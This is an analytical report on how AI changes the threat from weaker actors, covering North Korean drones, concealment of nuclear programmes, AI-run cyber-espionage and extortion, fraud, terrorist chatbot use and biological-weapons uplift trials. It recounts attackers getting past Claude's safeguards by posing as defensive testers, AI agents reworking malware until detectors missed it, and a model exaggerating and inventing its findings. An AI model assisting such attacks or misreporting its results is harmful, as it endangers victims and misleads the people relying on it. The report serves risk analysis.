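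Kim Jong-un has repeatedly ordered the development of AI drones since 2024, and his party made them a priority at its congress in February 2026. In October North Korea demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. Such a demonstration shows what the government wants its enemies to believe it can do, but not how well the weapons would work against an enemy that hides from them or jams them.

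Kim Sang-bae describes three sources of outside help for North Korea. Russia has supplied air defence and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024 and shared its experience of drone warfare. China may offer access to dual-use technology through joint research. The third source is open-source AI, which is available to everyone. Kim relies partly on unnamed reports, especially about the chips and the links with China, so these details are uncertain. If he is right about the chips, controls on the most advanced processors would stop North Korea from training a frontier model but not from putting a small model in a drone.

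### Hiding a weapons programme from inspectors

A state that wants a nuclear bomb must also hide its work from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors and from foreign satellites and spies. Inspectors look mainly for the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, because production usually requires large plants and leaves detectable traces, while a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory.

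AI might help a state hide a weapons programme by making it smaller and less conspicuous. It could replace specialists whose recruitment would attract attention, or simulate a design that the state would otherwise have to test. Combined with 3D printing, it might help the state make parts that it would otherwise have to order from abroad. Those trying to detect such programmes can also use AI, to search satellite images and trade records for signs of them.

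Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled this contest by scoring concealment and detection separately. The concealment score starts at 20, and commercial technology raises it smoothly towards a limit of 120. The detection score starts at 50 and rises by 5 points after three years and another 4 after seven, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis.

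If g is the concealment score minus the detection score, the chance of detection is 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4g)). This is almost 100% at the start, when g is −30, and 55% when the scores are equal. It never falls below 10%, because a spy or an accident could always expose the programme.

The model assumes that states start secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The expected number of undetected programmes, R, is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The chance of at least one undetected programme is 1 − e^(−R). When concealment technology improves slowly, R is 0.17 and the chance is 16%.

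Allison and Herzog also simulated an ambitious detection programme, with larger improvements after one, three and six years. In other runs, they let the rate of attempts rise up to fourfold once concealment was far ahead of detection, because more states might then be tempted.

| Time for concealment technology to double at first | Ordinary detection | Ambitious detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Ambitious detection, more states tempted |
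|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly removes the risk if concealment improves slowly, but it hardly helps if concealment improves at the fastest rate, unless more states are tempted to seek a bomb. At that rate, concealment overtakes ordinary detection after about 13 months, and the ambitious detection programme delays this by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

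The paper rightly presents its model as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast, because the assumptions determine much of the result. Concealment can reach 120, while detection reaches only 82 even with the ambitious programme, so concealment will exceed detection if it grows fast enough. The seven-month doubling time is based on recent progress in AI generally, but an AI system that becomes twice as good at programming does not make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide.

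One of the paper's claims also conflicts with its formula. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk when AI improves fastest. In the formula, the expected number of undetected programmes is proportional to one minus that minimum, so this change would reduce the number by only about 6%.

Montgomery has argued that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because many people already use it at work. Their argument is plausible for design and calculation, but a secret programme would still need uranium and the means to enrich it, which inspectors can keep looking for.

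## Cyberattacks, fraud and terrorism

Hacking doesn't require scarce materials such as uranium. Most of the work is reading and writing code, trying passwords and sorting stolen files, and a language model can do a good part of it. If AI gives weak actors abilities that only strong ones used to have, the change should therefore appear in cybercrime before it appears in missile programs.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

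In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

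The operators got around Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as a defensive security test. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved between computers and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. Few of the intrusions succeeded.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check what it reported, which a beginner might not know how to do. Because of this checking, an unreliable model saves less labour than its share of the work suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work and the model does 85 of them. The team can then run more than six intrusions in the time that one used to take, but only four if it also has to spend ten hours on each one checking the model's claims.

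Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski found the group's tools unsophisticated and largely open-source. The coordination and volume were new. The campaign therefore showed that AI could save a state agency a great deal of labour, but not that an amateur could run a similar campaign.

### Spies, students and extortionists

One campaign that Anthropic described in 2026 also came from a strong actor, a group of Russian-speaking operators whom the company links to the state espionage group Midnight Blizzard. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days taking apart a stolen drone vision system. They also broke into suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African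 government agency.

Security companies normally make spying expensive by learning to recognise a group's malicious software, which forces the group to build something new. In this campaign, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the software and, if so, altered it until the products no longer did. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", the cost now falls back on the defenders.

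The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, are closer to weak actors. They often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer records, and left it to work out how. One affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

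The AI did not make these people competent at everything. One of them, who had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords that programmers had left inside, exposed his own server's address and several of his credentials.

Anthropic also caught a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organisations. The group ran Claude around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group was more skilled than its two undergraduate members might suggest, since one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

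A lone French-speaking activist had the fewest resources of any of them. He used Claude to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, the website software, then used it to break into at least four sites. He took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, and some of them listed people's political opinions.

Anthropic's claim that such campaigns would have taken a team of specialists a year earlier is probably too strong. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that included British teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber, largely by tricking employees and using stolen passwords. Small groups could already break into large companies, but AI lets one or two people attack more victims at once, and more quickly.

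### What banned accounts can show

We can learn little about ordinary offenders from a few notable cases. The best source on them is Anthropic's set of 832 banned accounts, which *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed. Automated safeguards and investigators had caught the accounts, and the researchers kept only those with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

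| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help writing malicious software and hiding it. Far fewer used Claude to make decisions inside a network they had already entered, as the 2025 espionage group did.

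Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Because they added these instead of multiplying them, an account that produced working malware scored well above zero even with no known victim. The score measures how worried defenders should be and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

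Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest. This supports the idea that unskilled people can now get dangerous help, but the data cover only people who were caught.

The rise in risk is harder to interpret, because better detection alone could produce it. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk users misuse a model in each half of the year. The provider catches 200 of the low-risk users each time, but better detection raises the number of higher-risk users it catches from 100 to 250. The higher-risk share of the bans then rises from 33% to 56%, although misuse hasn't changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also say that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but that can't be inferred from a set of bans. The set leaves out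 the offenders Anthropic missed and everyone who used another company's model, and one person may hold several accounts.

The 2025 espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the catalogue's methods. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. According to Anthropic, anyone can now download free frameworks that do much of the same. These frameworks are a better reason than the risk scores to expect weaker actors to catch up.

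### Noisy attacks on old weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has found the volume of attacks more alarming than the methods. In March 2026 it reported on how well public models could attack a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. None finished it, although the open-weight Kimi K3 has since completed a different simulated attack in one attempt out of ten. The NCSC also observed that the models' attacks tended to create enough suspicious activity for defenders to spot them fairly easily.

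That last finding came from simulations, and the Russian group's self-repairing malware suggests that a capable operator can make AI quieter. Noise also matters less to an extortionist who will take any victim than to a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry, because the extortionist can fail many times and move on. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, at £65 per attempt, each break-in would cost £6,500 on average.

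The NCSC's findings on real attacks are firmer. The agency saw AI used in attacks, but in no case had it made a new class of attack possible, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the agency's 2026 review by the British trade association techUK. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and judged 80 of them nationally significant.

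The review covers only the year to 31 August 2026. Since September the NCSC has recorded a marked increase in attacks with autonomous penetration-testing tools, which companies use to look for holes in their own systems. The attackers still exploit simple, familiar weaknesses, but they can find in minutes ones that might have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported that many attackers combine the tools with cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. Some victims suffered break-ins and others lost services.

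The previously unknown flaws that the Changsha group and the French activist found don't really contradict the British evidence. Anthropic picks out its most novel cases, while the NCSC sees whatever British organisations report to it, most of which is bound to be routine.

It is only partly reassuring that these attacks exploit "familiar weaknesses", because automation makes attacks so easy that even a small firm with a bad password is worth targeting, as Brundage and colleagues predicted. Firms can still use well-known remedies, such as installing updates promptly, requiring more than a password and taking old systems off the internet, which work as well against an AI as against a person. The NCSC expects richer organisations to gain most from defensive AI while poorly funded ones fall behind. It also thinks it highly likely that ransomware attacks using AI-powered malware will hit Britain's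 critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

### Fraud and false identities

Fraud relies on people trusting strangers, which no software update can prevent. One operation that Anthropic disrupted was a network of fake dating apps on which AI played more than 4,700 invented people and reached at least 25,000 real ones, though many of them may have paid nothing. Romance fraud takes weeks of affectionate conversation with each victim, and criminal gangs have filled compounds with workers, many held by force, to type the messages. A model can replace those workers, and it doesn't matter if it makes things up, because the personas' lives are invented anyway.

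Criminals also exploit the demand for AI. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The software it had them install stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

North Korea uses false identities to get its IT workers hired for remote jobs at foreign companies. The workers send their wages to the government and sometimes steal their employer's data. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reported that the security company TrendAI has described applicants who changed their faces on camera, submitted CVs written by AI and used a chatbot to answer technical questions during live interviews. The workers have increasingly applied to AI companies.

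The US Justice Department has exposed a scheme that placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies. In at least one case, workers accessed sensitive technical information at a defence contractor developing AI-powered equipment. Nobody has established how many of these jobs depended on AI. American agencies were already warning employers about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, so the scheme worked without it. Many of the workers can do the job they apply for. AI mostly helps them communicate in fluent English and disguise their faces, and an employer who checks identity documents in person can still catch them.

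In hacking and fraud, AI has helped weaker actors work faster and at larger scale, but it is less clear whether it has given them wholly new abilities. Hackers and fraudsters can also fail many times with little harm to themselves, whereas a single mistake can kill a bomb-maker.

### How terrorist groups use AI

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of two jihadist groups in north-eastern Nigeria, Boko Haram and Islamic State West Africa Province. According to ADF Magazine, the former members said the groups had specialised AI units and trained members to use AI. They also said the groups had asked chatbots about planning attacks, repairing weapons and making explosives, and had got past some of the chatbots' safeguards.

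In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich writes that this use of AI dates back to 2023, and that the groups also studied their failed attacks with AI and learned to use drones as weapons. A former commander told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

The interviews are good evidence that the groups used AI, but weaker evidence that AI made them deadlier. The commander's confidence doesn't prove the answers were right, and models that make up stolen passwords can presumably make up advice about explosives too. Former fighters can describe their routines but can hardly know which attacks would have failed without a chatbot.

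In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. That is a serious failure of the models' safeguards. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test does not show how much they would add to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from the US Military Academy at West Point, finds little evidence that AI greatly improves what terrorists can do, though it accepts that AI makes some of their activities easier and more efficient, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the same title. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That is a good reason to doubt they will use hypersonic missiles, but a weaker reason to doubt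 they will use chatbots, which are already cheap and accessible and are getting more reliable. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect, which fits Juelich's interviews better than either alarm or dismissal.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one might occur.

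Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, discussed the work in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, so a cyberattack could qualify without hurting anyone. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost £1.9 billion by one estimate, would have met the damage threshold, though it wasn't terrorism.

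Casper expects the danger to come mainly from biological, chemical and cyber attacks, since companies and government institutes test for those. Juelich, one of his co-authors, has found experienced fighters using AI for guns, bombs and drones. Those fighters could well kill fifty people with such weapons before anyone kills that many with a pathogen.

He also predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because he thinks a developer who combines all the usual safeguards can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse. An attack with a well-protected closed model would prove him wrong. But the prediction can be tested fairly only if someone decides beforehand which models count as poorly safeguarded, since after an attack people may apply that label to any model the attackers used.

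Open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks an open model might match the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He is less precise about when an attack might happen, and sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

There is no public record of a mass-casualty attack that AI demonstrably made possible. Casper says there has been no major biological or chemical incident so far, and Juelich says the cases she knows of have not reached that level. But ASIS International, an association of security professionals, has written that chatbots have already helped people carry out "mass casualty events". Its examples are a man who asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, and a 16-year-old in Finland who planned with a chatbot for months before stabbing three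 classmates. Neither attack came close to causing fifty deaths or serious injuries.

Former members of Boko Haram say the group began using AI in 2023. Since then, it has carried out attacks that each killed more than fifty people. Nobody has publicly connected a chatbot's advice to any of these attacks, and the group was committing such massacres long before it had chatbots.

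## Whether AI brings biological weapons within reach

Terrorists have rarely killed with germs. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack this century, killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. People worry that AI might let someone without that scientist's training make a contagious pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease), which could kill millions.

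### Five barriers

An attacker must get past several barriers, and any one of them can stop him. He needs to know which agent to use and how others have produced it. He needs a sample or the ingredients, some of which governments and suppliers restrict. The United States has just imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. He also needs the laboratory skill to produce the agent without ruining it or infecting himself. Then he has to test whether the product causes disease and release it so that a harmful dose reaches people.

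AI lowers some of these barriers more than others. A chatbot can explain a scientific paper, draft a plan or suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't supply a sample or do the laboratory work.

Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of managing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of getting past each of the other four barriers. His chance of getting past all five is 0.1 × 0.2^4, or 1 in 6,250.

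| What AI improves | Chance of passing all five barriers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 6,250 |
| Knowledge, from 20% to 80% | About 1 in 1,560 |
| Knowledge as above, laboratory work from 10% to 20%, and testing from 20% to 40% | About 1 in 390 |

These figures are invented, but they show that a little help with laboratory work and testing can matter as much as a lot of help with knowledge. They also leave out any correlation between the barriers. Someone who is good at one stage is often good at the others, so a few attackers are far more dangerous than the average attacker.

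### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money, its own buildings and many members with science degrees. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. From 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and later anthrax. It sprayed what it made in and around Tokyo several times without killing anyone. One member fell into a tank of supposedly deadly bacteria and did not fall ill. In 1993 the cult sprayed liquid from the roof of its Tokyo building. Scientists who later examined samples from the site found a nearly harmless strain of anthrax that vets use in an animal vaccine.

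The cult did better with chemistry. Its nerve gas, sarin, killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

Lack of hands-on skill explains only part of this. Choosing a vaccine strain was a mistake about materials that a competent adviser, perhaps even a chatbot, might have caught. But Endo also had to keep large cultures alive and uncontaminated, notice when something had gone wrong and work out why. Biologists learn much of this by working beside someone experienced. Researchers call such know-how tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down or teach.

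Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together easy and difficult skills. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent engineered pandemics. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. By their estimate, adapting a procedure to a new laboratory takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, which huge numbers of students already have.

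Aum's record is some reason to be cautious about that last claim. Endo presumably had the basic skills, yet he either did not notice that his products were harmless or could not fix them.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of whether AI can supply the missing skill is a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

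The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) to forecast the results.

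| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate the survey had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, though we can learn almost nothing from a difference of one person. It did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also got further through the procedures. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

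Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Their model gives a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74, which would cut the chance of success by about a quarter, and 2.62. It gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

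Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense for skills that people learn by watching, such as keeping a culture sterile or telling healthy cells from sick ones. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial found no statistically significant difference, but it was too small to rule out an important one. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

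The participants' work was also easier than an attacker's in some ways, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, let participants do the tasks separately and used models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. But participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four working weeks, and could not study the subject at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend years on it.

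The models may be the biggest limitation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It focused on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of the group produced the right DNA, so poor laboratory technique seemed to have stopped the rest.

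The participants' notebooks suggested otherwise. Many had requested several pieces, both right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

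If better advice had put all 60 people who requested materials on the right path, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have produced the right DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who were already on the right path may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The 25 would also still have had to finish the other tasks. But the reanalysis shows that part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was a software error, which developers can fix much faster than people can learn laboratory work.

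Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Most newer evidence comes from computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a test in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of such tasks in biology. These results can overstate how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, but it did not give them the skills of a virologist.

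GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials every six months if possible. It adds that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### Copying a known agent and designing a new one

The trial is relevant mainly to novices who want to copy an agent that others have already made. An expert team or a state programme might instead design a new agent or make an existing one more dangerous. Such groups already have laboratories and trained staff, so AI removes fewer barriers for them, but they can make better use of it.

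Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, says that AI amplifies such people's expertise without removing the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises an article in The Guardian. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) says that governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state.

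For creating new biological agents, chatbots may matter less than specialised models trained on biological data. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used such models to write complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect only bacteria, and skilled scientists built and tested them.

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers set drug-discovery software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and got 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were designs for chemicals, and nobody made them. In both cases AI sped up design, which is only one part of making a weapon.

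### How developers rate their models

Anthropic's safety policy also distinguishes between known and new weapons. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

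As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, although it says it can't be fully confident that they do. On a test of virology questions that include images, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. The Active Site trial is a good reason not to read too much into such scores.

Anthropic has judged that none of its models reaches CB-2, but in June 2026 it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When outside biologists planned catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, they gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. The model also got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten, presented guesses as figures and seldom had original ideas. Users who didn't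 know how to challenge it missed more of its errors and carried them into their plans.

That pattern favours experts over novices. But in another exercise, teams of general microbiologists used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of plant-disease specialists. A capable model may therefore help experts in one field work in a neighbouring one.

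The November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not reach CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's results from a similar exercise. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work with the model would have taken 15 working days without it. But no plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Working seven times faster does not bring a team much closer to a weapon if its plan is unworkable, although it leaves more time to improve the plan.

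Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. This is a fair criticism, because without a stated test a company can keep deciding that its latest model falls just short of the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, wants independent risk assessments and new tests developed with outsiders.

OpenAI uses two similar levels. A model is "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and did the same with GPT-5 the following month. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice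 cause severe harm, so this too was a precaution.

These ratings determine which safeguards a company should apply, but the company may fail to apply them. Anthropic left its biological filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's own risk report.

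### Five cases from Anthropic's files

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support a biological weapons programme. The scientists worked in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models, and four of the five projects had links to a state or its armed forces. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, or claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

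| Research | Civilian purpose | Reason for concern | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The work would take place at a military institute | Blocked the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Recognising dangerous natural strains early | A strain that spread between people could cause a pandemic | Confined the researcher to two weaker models |
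| Studying how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Weakening the viruses | The same knowledge could help strengthen them | Allowed it |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venom toxins | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some designs could paralyse people | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning several toxins | Mostly medical treatments | The researcher wanted progress reports to be vague about what the agents were | Mostly allowed it |

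The first and third cases give some idea of what AI contributed. After the initial block, the chikungunya scientists used Claude to help edit later papers, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model that falls short of CB-2. Writing a grant application takes skill, and a scientist who can finish one in an hour has more time for experiments. But Claude did none of the experiments, and the laboratory already had access to high-containment facilities.

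Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want American models for dual-use research and will evade its controls to get them, but it does not present them as evidence of an imminent attack. Both judgements seem right. The researcher's request for vague progress reports is suspicious, but laboratories also hide the details of unpublished work from competitors, and scientists elsewhere do similar experiments on bird flu to prepare for pandemics.

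Anthropic found some of this research by searching 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". The search turned up about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of American or European laboratories might also have found plenty of dual-use work. Anthropic has removed the details readers would need to make that comparison or to judge how worrying the five institutions are.

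### Why a filter cannot read intent

Anthropic screens biology requests with classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous text. A classifier can detect a request for help with a well-known weapon, but when a scientist asks how a toxin acts on nerves, it can't determine whether the scientist wants to relieve pain or cause paralysis.

Scientists may not know whether their own work is meant for weapons. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An attacker who states an intent to kill is easy to block but probably not very competent.

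Filters can use other clues, such as who the customer is and what else they have asked, but dangerous users are so rare that even a good filter will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10,000 biologists use a model and 10 of them are planning harm. A filter that flags nine of the 10 and 5% of everyone else will flag about 500 innocent biologists, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are dangerous.

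A company can accept that drawback for the few requests that could lead to a catastrophe, but not for all of biology. Anthropic designed its original filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so it deliberately let the venom and toxin work through. The company has since become much stricter with its strongest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos, blocks most biology research tasks. Opus 5, which drafted the grant application, answers the blocked requests instead.

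Scientists who need more can apply for vetted access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Access then depends on who is asking rather than on the content of the request, which is more promising for work like the toxin research. Vetting would not have settled the chikungunya case, however, because the people involved were real virologists with a plausible civilian purpose.

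### The sceptics' case

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that chatbots like Claude have so far had a "relatively limited" effect on biological risk, according to enikos.gr. *MIT Technology Review* reports that quite a few scientists consider current protections sufficient.

Skeptics have good evidence. Aum's biological weapons program failed despite the group's money and trained staff. The novices in the Active Site trial had a free laboratory, free materials and unfiltered models, but only about one in twenty finished. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. The closest thing to a real terrorist case is an alleged plot in India, where police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn about ricin,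 a poison that doesn't spread from person to person. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

The absence of attacks is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of a major biological attack were 2% a year, there would be an 82% chance of a decade without one. But people could use the same calculation to defend almost any alarming claim about a rare event, so those who warn about AI need to show that it makes an attack more likely.

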